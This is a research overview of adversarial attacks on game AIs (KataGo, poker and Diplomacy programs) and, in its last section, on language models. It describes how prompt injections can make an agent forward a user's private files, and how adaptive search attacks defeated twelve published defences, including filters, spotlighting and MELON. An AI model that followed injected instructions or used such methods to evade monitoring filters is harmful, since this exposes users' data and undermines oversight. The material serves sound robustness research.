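### Training on hand-made positions

Wu created a set of positions based on the cyclic adversary's games. Starting in December 2022, KataGo began 0.08% of its self-play games from these positions. When online players found other kinds of ring, Wu added positions for those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

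The researchers attacked the repaired networks mostly by fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further instead of starting from random weights. Wang and colleagues had already fine-tuned their original adversary against KataGo's network of May 2023, and Tseng and colleagues continued with networks from December 2023 and May 2024. The adversary used 600 visits a move in every match.

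| KataGo network | Attack | Adversary's training in GPU-days (share of KataGo's) | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unrepaired | Original cyclic | 2,223 (10%) | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 3,378 (13%) | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 1,865 (6%) | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,476 (13%) | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,476 (13%) | 65,536 | 27% |
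| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 3,671 (9%) | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 3,671 (9%) | 65,536 | 56% |

The original attack's share is 10% here, compared with 14% in Wang and colleagues' paper, because the later study uses a higher estimate of how much training KataGo received. The researchers estimate that 64 visits are enough to make the December 2023 network superhuman.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December network to the training data. Against the May 2024 network, the older cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. The researchers then trained the adversary with the larger ring. It beat the new network more often than the previous cyclic adversary had beaten the old one.

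The training figures in the table include the training of the networks that each adversary started from. Without that, the three cyclic attacks on repaired networks took about 1,155, 1,098 and 293 GPU-days, so the compute needed for an attack did not rise as KataGo's training on rings continued. This doesn't mean KataGo was becoming easier to exploit. The researchers suspect that the December adversary had settled by chance on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve. It had also spent a long time training against a series of intermediate KataGo networks.

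The repair made KataGo harder to beat. The unrepaired network lost 72% of games even with ten million visits, while the May 2024 network lost 56% with only 65,536 visits. The December adversary also built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that fewer shapes still worked.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had copied the original attack by hand, copied these too. *Positional adversarial training*, the researchers' commentary on the games, reports that he beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the larger ring. With the narrower ring, he failed more than 20 times at 512 visits. He succeeded after arranging for his last threat against the ring to also be a valuable capture, which made it look like an ordinary move.

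### The gift attack

The gift attack relies on a superko rule instead of rings. The rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo has a stone in a small space beside one of the adversary's weak groups, and it needlessly adds a second, the gift. The adversary captures both with a single stone. KataGo would normally recapture that stone, but the rule forbids it because this would restore the board as it was before the gift. The adversary's group, which should have died, can then make two eyes and live.

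In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. A similar offer at move 344 brought a dead group back to life, and another at move 366 decided the game.

Wu wrote in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the study, that he had looked at the network's raw outputs and found that its predictions in these positions are the same whichever version of the superko rule is in use. The same shape is fairly common in real games, where the moves usually come in a different order and the gift does no harm. His best guess is that the network generalised from those games and did not learn the rare exception.

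The loss is only two or three moves away, so a modest amount of search usually finds it, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply when KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine made the attack work only against KataGo with one visit, and failed at 256 and 512. Against this attack, the December network therefore did badly on two measures, because the attack took little training and a person would easily avoid the blunder. It did fairly well on how much extra thinking time helped.

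The gift attack may also be the one weakness in the study that Wu really repaired. None of the later adversaries was trained to revive it, so the evidence covers only the old version.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu could add positions only after someone had discovered an attack. Tseng and colleagues wanted to know whether a defender could go through the possible attacks in advance by alternately training the attacker and the victim.

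One experiment started with the unrepaired KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim was trained first, playing 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The new victim was then frozen, and the adversary was fine-tuned against it. This gave the victim far more games against an attacker than KataGo's own training did, and nobody had to write positions by hand.

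At 256 visits, each repaired victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, and it still resisted all the earlier ones. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play Go badly. The repairs also somewhat reduced the victim's ordinary strength. The final victim lost 66% of its games to the unrepaired network when both used 4,096 visits, though it was still far above human level.

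After the ninth repair, the researchers trained a ninth adversary. It won 59% of games against the program at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against the program at more than 512.

They also trained two adversaries without any games against the intermediate victims, as an outside attacker might. The "atari" adversary began from an early network that had not yet learned a cyclic attack. It still learned one, which leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning the victim could capture them on the next move. It won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits. The "stall" adversary began from the finished cyclic adversary and won 91%. At 4,096 visits, these rates fell to 4% and 5%.

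These two adversaries could win without searching more than the victim. They used 600 visits to the victim's 512, but about half of an adversary's visits use its own much smaller network, so its search takes less computation than the victim's. When the researchers cut the adversaries' search to 64 visits, the atari adversary still won more than half its games, and the stall adversary did as well as before.

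The two attacks' failure at high visits is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the repair will last. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The atari adversary's progress had stalled after 1,401 GPU-days, and the researchers could not tell whether more training would have produced a similar jump. The ninth adversary shows that attacks on the final victim exist at high visits.

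A record of what each round took gives some indication of whether the attacker's costs were rising.

| Round | Repair (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Most victim visits in the attack's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
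| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The later attacks seem to have been harder to train. The first two adversaries reached 1,024 visits with a few hundred GPU-days each. Those in rounds five to eight never got past 64, and the ninth needed about a thousand GPU-days to reach 512.

The comparison is rough, though. The first attack used 703 GPU-days, and 238 is an estimate of what it would have taken with better settings. In round four, the researchers used about 420 GPU-days on a training plan they later thought unnecessary, and changed a setting that probably made the victim play more strongly in training. They also stopped several rounds early to save computation. Even if the computation needed for an attack did rise, the ninth attack used less than 4% as much as the final victim's whole training.

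### Which costs to compare

The same experiment can make attacks look much cheaper than defence or much more expensive, depending on what one divides by.

| Cost of attack (GPU-days) | Compared with (GPU-days) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary and all its predecessors: 7,337 | Final victim's whole training: 28,296 | 26% |
| Ninth attack alone: 1,005 | Final victim's whole training: 28,296 | 4% |
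| Ninth attack alone: 1,005 | Ninth repair alone: 85 | 12 times |
| All nine attacks: 5,114 | All nine repairs: 282 | 18 times |

The percentages are low mainly because learning to play Go at this level takes so much training. Of the 28,296 GPU-days, KataGo's original training used 21,681 and the nine repairs used 282. The remaining 6,300 or so went into adversaries, because the researchers include the compute for attacks the victim trained on in the victim's total.

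The computation used to train the victim is the right baseline for the claim that attacks need little computation, but it is little help in predicting who would win a long contest. Once the victim has been trained, each side needs computation only for its next attack or repair, and in these nine rounds the attacks took 18 times as much as the repairs.

That ratio favours the defender only if someone else supplies the attacks, because a repair of this kind can't begin until the defender has an attack to train on. A defender who wants to stay ahead must find the attacks as well as train against them, and in this experiment finding them took about 95% of the combined computation. The alternative is to wait for outsiders to attack and then repair the system. This takes very little computation, but the system loses to those attacks until it is repaired, which matters much more for a bank than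 for a Go program.

An outside attacker also doesn't have to repeat the whole series. The stall adversary took 211 GPU-days beyond the original cyclic adversary, less than the nine repairs combined, but it worked only at moderate visit counts.

KataGo's own repair took similarly little computation. Its training between December 2022 and May 2024 took about 18,400 GPU-days, but only a few tenths of a percent of the games started from ring positions. If those games took a proportional share of the computation, they used perhaps 50 GPU-days, not counting the work of writing the positions. The attack on the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days of training beyond what the adversary it started from had already received.

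Neither experiment shows what a large repair would achieve. The nine repairs together used only 1.3% as much computation as KataGo's original training. A developer might reasonably use ten times that much to fix a serious weakness, but nobody has tested a repair of that size.

### Replacing the convolutional network

In his comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu blamed the ring error on convolution combined with scarce data. Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by training a vision transformer, which relates distant points on the board directly. Other groups had trained transformers on games played by convolutional programs and by people, and those transformers could have picked up the weakness from the games, but this one learned only by playing against itself.

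The transformer plays at about the level of the best humans when it uses 32,768 visits. A version with 65,536 visits won two of three games against professionals.

Without retraining, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits with a ring, which he found the easiest of the attacks he copied.

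One position on an 11 by 11 board isolates the error. Black is winning, but the transformer, with 512 visits, gives White about an 80% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which is about right. The board is small enough that distance between stones is unlikely to be the cause.

How large the attack on the transformer looks depends on which system's training compute it is compared with. The transformer took only 563 GPU-days to train, far fewer than KataGo. Fine-tuning the adversary took 409 GPU-days, or 73% as many as training the transformer, and all of the adversary's training, including the stages before fine-tuning, took 467% as many. The attack is therefore good evidence that the weakness doesn't require convolution, but it doesn't show that this transformer could be exploited with little compute relative to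 its own training.

The transformer became vulnerable early in its training and showed no sign of becoming less so as it improved. For comparison, the researchers trained a small convolutional network in the same way. It became vulnerable at a lower level of skill, so transformers may be slightly more robust at a given strength. The researchers also cite another group's test of a hybrid network, which handled ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. A much deeper transformer, or some other design, might still solve the problem.

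### Why training on rings did not remove the weakness

Convolution has been ruled out as a necessary cause of the vulnerability, so explanations now focus on the games the networks train on. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spots rarely exploits a faulty way of judging whether groups are safe.

That accounts for the original weakness, but the victim in the nine-round experiment played nearly a fifth of its games against adversaries that build rings. In a comment in *Beyond the Board*, Wu suggests why this wasn't enough. Ring fights vary in the size of the ring, whether it has an eye and how large, how solidly its stones connect, whether the group inside is alive, how many liberties each group has, and several other ways. Ten such features with only two possibilities each would give 1,024 kinds of fight. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but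 self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn. Once an adversary finds one kind of ring that works, it gains little by trying others, so each round gives the victim many examples of only a few kinds.

The attacks in the nine rounds fit this account. Some adversaries built a large group inside the ring and others a tiny one, and they placed the ring in different parts of the board. To a human player these are minor variations, because cyclic attacks in general can be countered by capturing the group inside before the ring runs out of liberties. An amateur can do this almost every time, so none of the repaired programs is human-robust, even by the weakest version of the definition.

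The same method worked better on another of KataGo's weaknesses. Early versions misplayed a notoriously difficult opening called the Flying Dagger, and Wu eventually fixed the problem by adding positions from that opening to the training. The transformer, which never trained on those positions, lost one of its games against professionals after misplaying the same opening. Hand-picked examples can evidently repair a weakness confined to one family of opening moves, but rings can arise almost anywhere on the board and in far more forms.

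Two separate repairs, one using hand-made positions and the other using thousands of games against adversaries, missed some of the same rings. The ninth adversary had never trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, but it beat that network in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. In the reverse match, the cyclic adversary trained against the December network won only 5% of games against the final victim of the nine rounds.

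Each known repair left a version of the same attack that worked, and the networks never learned the general rule that amateurs use. A large enough collection of ring positions might still eventually cover the important cases, since fixed attacks were easy to block, two of the three attacks on the final victim weakened when it searched with many visits, and the defenders had used few resources.

The pessimistic reading seems better supported for repairs of the size tried, but it is narrower than the persistence claim. Nearly all the successful attacks exploited one known weakness that the program had never fully overcome, so they are weak evidence that new weaknesses would keep appearing once a program could handle rings reliably. The gift attack is the only clear example of a different weakness, and it worked only when KataGo searched relatively little.

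### A repaired decoder for quantum errors

A small experiment outside games shows a weakness moving after a repair. Quantum computers make frequent errors, so they spread information over many components and check them repeatedly. A program called a decoder infers from the check results whether an error has corrupted the stored information. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, Ikeda (2025) attacked a neural-network decoder trained on data from a Google experiment. The adversary could flip individual check results and tried to make the decoder report an error where there was none.

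The adversary succeeded on 91.2% of test samples, with an average of 1.02 flips, and relied mostly on one bit. Ikeda then retrained the decoder on these attacks, keeping the original labels. The old adversary's success rate fell to 16.2%, and the decoder's ordinary accuracy fell from about 96% to 94.5%. A new adversary, trained from scratch against the retrained decoder, learned to exploit a different bit.

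This is a suitable test of the persistence claim because the attacker adapted to the repair. But Ikeda gives no overall success rate for the new adversary, so it is unclear how much harder the decoder became to attack, if at all. Ikeda also reports more successful attacks on the original weak bit than there were test samples, which makes the counts hard to interpret.

The decoder is also an unusually simple victim. Its eight-bit input has only 256 possible values, so a developer could check every one. A flipped check result may be a real reason to suspect an error, so the decoder isn't necessarily wrong to change its answer. The retraining nevertheless taught it to answer "no error". A decoder that always gave that answer would be right 92% of the time in this dataset. The experiment is a useful illustration, but it adds little to the evidence from Go.

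### Untried remedies and untested networks

Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on a large enough collection of attacks. Since finding attacks took most of the computation in their experiment, they propose looking for ways to produce them with less. One is latent adversarial training, in which the attacker changes the activity inside the victim's network directly instead of searching for moves that would cause the change. This could give the defender many more attacks for the same computation, but nobody has shown that it would cover the rings that a real opponent can build.

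They also suggest training methods that maintain a varied population of strategies or aim directly at equilibrium, which might discover rings without a dedicated attacker. Another suggestion is to let the program update while adversaries are still learning to exploit it, instead of freezing it.

In May 2024 the KataGo project began releasing stronger and larger networks, which the researchers did not test because their modified software would have needed further work to run them. KataGo was still being developed in May 2026, according to its release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). No independent test of a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026 against newly trained adversaries has been found, so the published win rates may not describe the program that people use now.

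## Games in which exploitability has been measured or driven down

Tseng and colleagues' list of untried remedies for Go includes training that aims directly at equilibrium. Poker researchers have worked this way for years, and in one form of the game they have almost eliminated exploitability. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta published Cepheus, a program for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, which is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. They calculated that a perfect exploiter would win an average of only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it.

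If the big blind is a dollar, a perfect exploiter would win an average of about a tenth of a cent a hand. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 75 cents a hand. Luck typically moves the result of a single hand by about five dollars, so the exploiter would need about 100 million hands before its average winnings were two standard errors above zero. That would take more than a century at 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day.

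### How regret minimisation works

Cepheus used a version of counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. A player's regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned so far by always taking that action. In the simplest method, regret matching, the player ignores actions with negative regret and chooses each of the others with a probability proportional to its regret.

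Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random in the first round, and the opponent plays paper. Rock would have scored −1, paper 0 and scissors 1, compared with an average of 0 for a random choice. Only scissors has positive regret, so the player chooses it next. If the opponent then plays rock, scissors scores −1, whereas rock would have scored 0 and paper 1. The regrets now total 0 for rock, 2 for paper and 1 for scissors, so in the third round the player chooses paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3.

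If both players learn this way in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, even though each player's current strategy may keep swinging. As the regret per round shrinks towards zero, neither player could have gained much by always doing something else against the other's average play. At an exact equilibrium, neither could gain anything by switching. Getting ten times closer to equilibrium can take a hundred times as many rounds.

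Poker has too many complete strategies for a player to track a regret for each. Counterfactual regret minimisation instead keeps separate regrets at every decision point, meaning every combination of the player's cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. It weights these regrets by how likely chance and the opponent are to bring the game to that point, as if the player had been trying to get there. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at these points, so reducing each one separately is enough to drive down the regret for the whole game.

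This corrects the main fault of ordinary self-play, which can leave mistakes unexploited when both players share them. A full pass through the game calculates what every action would have earned, including actions that neither player takes. If one player makes a mistake, the other's regret for not exploiting it grows until they do.

Limit hold'em, with about 10^14 decision points, is just small enough for this. According to Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, the calculation took more than 900 processor-years and the finished strategy fills 11 terabytes. The game is also small enough to compute an exact best response, so Cepheus's exploitability figure is exact rather than a lower bound from an attacker that might have missed a stronger exploit.

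Cepheus is a frozen policy, but an opponent who studied all 11 terabytes of it could gain no more than that tenth of a cent. It randomises afresh in each hand, unlike the automata that lose every round once the exploiter knows which one it faces. This limits the deployment claim, because freezing a system and letting attackers query it helps them only if the system has errors worth exploiting. The existence claim is still technically true, since 0.986 thousandths is more than zero, but it has no practical importance here.

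### Strong programs that lose more than a player who always folds

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, which raises the number of decision points to more than 10^160. The leading programs of 2016 therefore used regret minimisation to approximate an equilibrium of a smaller game, which grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. During real play, they treated each situation as the most similar one in the smaller game.

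These programs looked close to perfect when judged by their results against each other. Lisý and Bowling note that the top three in that year's Annual Computer Poker Competition finished less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand apart. They designed an attack called local best response to find out how the programs would do against a dedicated opponent.

The attack keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands that the victim might hold. Whenever the victim acts, the attack multiplies each probability by the chance that the victim would act that way with that hand. For each bet it could make, it then calculates how often the victim would fold and how often its own cards would win if nobody bet again, and it picks the most profitable bet. The attack needs no training, but it must be able to query the victim's strategy for every hand.

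| Program | Attacker may only fold or call | Attacker may bet in every round | Attacker may bet only in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

The numbers are the attacker's average winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A program that folded every hand would lose 750, and each of these programs lost more than four times that to this attacker. Act1, which lost to Slumbot in the competition, was the least exploitable of the four.

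The table also shows that a failed attack does not prove an agent is hard to exploit. When the method can bet in every round, it bets heavily as soon as it is ahead, before it has learned much about the victim's cards. A tester who tried only that setting would have underestimated the exploitability of the two Hyperborean programs by a factor of eight.

Grouping hands together caused most of the losses, but limiting the bet sizes caused some too. Lisý and Bowling tested another program that distinguished every hand but considered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. The program had nearly solved this simplified game, since an exact best response limited to the same actions won only 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand. When the attacker could use other bet sizes, which the program treated as the nearest size it knew, the attacker won 2,403 thousandths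 per hand.

In 2017 the Alberta group published DeepStack, which makes a fresh calculation at every decision instead of using a fixed strategy table. Local best response lost to it, so DeepStack did better than the programs in the table. That loss doesn't put an upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability, because the result can depend on which bets local best response is allowed to use. Timbers and colleagues cite a case in which it lost 867 thousandths a hand to one policy, then won 46 from the same policy with a different choice of bets.

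### An attacker that learns

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues wanted an attack that works in any two-player zero-sum game, so they trained a neural network to estimate how much each position is worth against a particular victim. The attacker then searches ahead, much as Wang and colleagues' adversary later did against KataGo. In games with hidden cards, each step of the search first draws a hand for the victim, using the exact probabilities implied by the victim's play so far. The search uses the victim's own policy to choose the victim's moves.

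In no-limit poker, this attack won 47.9 big blinds a hand from a player who calls or raises at random, while the best version of local best response won 24.4. In limit poker, the version of the attack published in 2022 won 97% of what a perfect exploiter could win from a player who always calls, and 90% of what one could win from a player who acts at random.

Timbers and colleagues also attacked agents built like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays chess, shogi and Go. They report that the method could exploit strong agents even when those agents searched ahead. AlphaZero learns by self-play without tracking regrets, so this result is consistent with KataGo's defeats. The attacker trained for 100,000 steps, an eighth as many as the original AlphaZero, but on more than a hundred specialised processors.

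### Training against a population

A developer who can't traverse the whole game tree can still try to train against many different opponents. Policy-space response oracles, a method Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, builds a pool of strategies for each player. It plays the strategies in the pools against each other, finds an equilibrium of the resulting payoff table, and trains a best response to that equilibrium mixture. It then adds the new strategy to the pool and repeats the process.

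In rock-paper-scissors, a pool that starts with rock adds paper, which beats it. With only those two, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no strategy can beat that on average. In larger games, the pool may need a large share of all strategies, and each trained response is only approximately the best.

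DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank of human players at the computer game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a more elaborate population of agents, called the league. Its main agents played against themselves and earlier members of the league. Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, while league exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. Adversarial policies were therefore part of AlphaStar's training.

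Ding's thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares such methods in the fighting game Street Fighter II. For each method, Ding froze the highest-rated agents and trained a new exploiter against them until it stopped improving.

| Training method | Training steps, left / right player (millions) | Exploiter's win rate against left / right player |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents learning side by side | 46 / 46 | 96% / 91% |
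| The same, with one learning more slowly | 51 / 46 | 96% / 90% |
| Playing against all earlier versions equally | 262 / 244 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 176 / 161 | 97% / 88% |
| League with exploiters | 647 / 630 | 94% / 94% |

An agent trained only against the game's built-in opponents lost 99% of its games to an exploiter, so the population methods helped a little at best. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment.

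However, these victims were not strong players. The game's built-in opponent had a higher rating than most of them, and the league was a small copy of AlphaStar's, with four agents for each side. The exploiters had as much training as they could use, so the experiment shows that exploits existed but doesn't show that they could be found with little computation.

Another experiment in the thesis had more success with Nash-DQN, Ding's method for seeking an equilibrium directly. It learns the value of each pair of simultaneous actions and solves the resulting small game at every step. Ding tested it on six simple two-player video games, five of them Atari games. In five of the six, a newly trained exploiter could not score above zero against the best Nash-DQN agent. Against agents trained with policy-space response oracles, the exploiter scored below zero in only one game.

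In the boxing game, an agent trained by self-play learned to hide in a corner, and once the exploiter found it there, the exploiter won by an average of 99 points. Against Nash-DQN, the exploiter lost by 90. It was evidently far from a best response, which would earn at least zero in a symmetrical game because the exploiter could get zero by copying its victim. The 90-point loss therefore can't be Nash-DQN's true exploitability. Nash-DQN mostly remained hard to exploit when Ding gave exploiters five times as much training, but a different kind of attacker might do better.

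### How much a varied population adds to the cost of an attack

If a developer can't make a system unexploitable, it may be enough to ensure that finding an exploit takes a lot of computation. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, measured how much it takes in two small games. They trained each victim against *n* opponents that started from different random weights and kept learning. Every opponent trained for as many steps as the victim, so the defence took *n* + 1 times as much computation as the victim's own training.

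In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Czempin and Gleave trained victims for 25 million steps. An attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat victims trained by self-play. Training the victim against 80 opponents roughly doubled the steps an attacker needed, but multiplied the defender's computation by 81. Attackers that kept training still beat these victims on average. Some self-play victims were hard to exploit even without this defense.

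The defence worked much better in Simple Push, where one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to infer it from the first player's movements. Two opponents were enough to protect the second player, and adding more made little difference. Attackers then needed at least as many training steps as the victim, and even with twice as many they gained only a small advantage.

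Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend on how many distinct strategies a game offers, not on how many positions it has. Simple Push has only a handful of strategies. If they are right, a developer could protect some fairly complicated systems with a small population of opponents, though probably not Go systems, because Go has many kinds of ring.

Simple Push also provided a cleaner test of the idea from the robot experiments that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what it observes. In the original version of the game, Czempin and Gleave found no successful adversary. They then let the players send each other messages, which added to what each player observed but didn't otherwise affect the game or the score. Adversaries succeeded when there were 50 or more possible messages, but not when there were fewer than 25.

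### Diplomacy and Stratego

In Diplomacy, a board game about war between European powers, players write down their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. Predictable players are easy to exploit, as in rock-paper-scissors, but a Diplomacy player often has more than 10^20 possible moves in a turn. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA for a two-player version between France and Austria.

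DORA combines several methods that worked in smaller games. Each turn, one network proposes a few dozen candidate moves for each player and another estimates their outcomes. Regret matching then finds an approximate equilibrium among these candidates. During training, DORA also searches small variations on the candidates for better replies and adds any it finds. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that an exact version of the basic procedure, which uses a table instead of networks, converges to equilibrium.

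DORA won 87% of 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck, even though the players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. Bakhtin and colleagues then froze DORA and trained agents to exploit it. One that treated DORA as a black box won 77.0% of games. Another, which started from DORA's networks and used modified training to learn a best response, won 90.5%.

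Some of that advantage could come from playing better in general. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that one superhuman Go program can beat another in nearly every game without training against it. They also note that an exploiter has an easier task than its victim, because it doesn't have to balance its move probabilities to stay unpredictable.

Part of DORA's weakness came from moves it never considered. In one example position, France has a strong game unless Austria finds one of two moves, and a random search would find one of them about once in a million tries. When DORA searched for extra candidate moves during play as well as in training, the stronger exploiter's win rate fell from 90.5% to 85.8%.

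Some programs for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces, also aim at equilibrium. DeepMind's DeepNash beat expert players in 2022, and Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a much stronger program in 2025. Beating people is weak evidence about exploitability because, as DORA's results show, even experts with unlimited practice can miss weaknesses that a trained attacker finds. A convincing test would be to freeze the Stratego programs and train new opponents against them, as Bakhtin and colleagues did with DORA.

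### How far the poker result extends

Cepheus, DORA and the no-limit poker programs all aim at an equilibrium and randomise their play, but DORA and the no-limit programs lost heavily to dedicated opponents. The important difference seems to be how much of the game their training covered. Cepheus's training considered every action at every decision point of the game it would play. The no-limit programs covered a simplified game, and DORA covered only the moves that its networks proposed.

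Adding storage cannot extend that coverage to larger games. At Cepheus's rate of 11 terabytes for 10^14 decision points, a table for no-limit poker would take about 10^147 terabytes. A neural network avoids the table by generalising from the situations it was trained on. It is then safe only if it generalises correctly to situations an attacker chooses, which KataGo failed to do with rings.

Exact measurement of exploitability is also limited to small games. Cepheus's developers could compute its remaining error and keep training until it was negligible. Developers of larger systems have only lower bounds from attacks.

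Randomising is essential in poker and Diplomacy, where an opponent could exploit predictable choices. In Go, both players see the whole board and take turns, so there is an unexploitable strategy that uses no randomness. Choosing randomly between moves would not correct a Go network that misjudges a doomed group as safe.

With more than two players, even a perfect equilibrium loses its guarantee, because the others may be playing a different equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA on the full seven-player version of Diplomacy, where equally good players would average 14.3% of the points. A single DORA scored 11% against six copies of an older program that had learned from human games, and that program scored 1.1% against six copies of DORA. They then trained DORA again from a different random start, and each of the two versions scored between 3% and 8% alone against six copies of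 the other.

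## Experiments on language models: adaptive attacks and scaling

A language model's safeguards have no known equilibrium that training could approach. Nobody can measure their exploitability exactly, although Cepheus's developers did this for limit poker. Researchers instead have to attack the model and count how often the attacks succeed.

Researchers study two main kinds of attack on language models. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as explaining how to commit a crime. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, an email might contain text that makes an assistant forward its user's private files. The danger is greatest for agents, models that can act through tools such as email or a web browser.

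An attacker targeting a language model is in much the same position as KataGo's adversary. The model's weights usually stay fixed between releases, anyone with an account can query it, and a failed attempt normally carries little penalty. Researchers can also train the attacker by reinforcement learning, as they did in Go. A second language model writes the attacks and receives more reward the closer the victim comes to obeying them.

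The rules of Go decide who has won, but in language model experiments researchers have to define success themselves. For a prompt injection, the test can be simple, such as whether the agent sent the email. For a jailbreak, researchers often use another language model to classify the answer as harmful or not, and that model can make mistakes.

A language model also has no game value that it could guarantee against every attacker. It can guarantee an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request, but then it is useless. A low success rate therefore means little unless we also measure how well the model does its ordinary work. The success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

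### Twelve defences and the attacks that broke them

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically used a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program that nobody had adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and adapted it. The defences fall into four groups:

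- Prompting: Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and 98% of the time against RPO.
- Training on attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a success rate of 2%, which rose to 96%. Adapted attacks beat the other two in every case tested.
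- Filters: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate program to flag suspicious text. Attacks succeeded about 90% of the time or more against three of them, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.
- Secret tests: Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a hidden password while it reads the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of tampering. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the trained attacker got past it in every case. MELON runs the agent again without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. With one underlying model, an attacker who didn't know about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

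For the prompt injections, Nasr and colleagues mostly used a search program. A language model proposes new attack texts, the victim responds to each, and another model scores the results from 1 to 10. The program keeps the promising texts and builds on them, for up to 800 queries. The results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro include a useful control, an agent with no added defence:

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
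|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON both looked perfect against the fixed attack. PIGuard gave the most protection against the search, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as without it. Many successful attack texts looked harmless, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate material.

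The choice of model often mattered more than the defence. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and no added defence, the fixed attack never worked and the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Spotlighting lowered that to 47%, although it had made almost no difference with Gemini. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger search would succeed against GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't run one.

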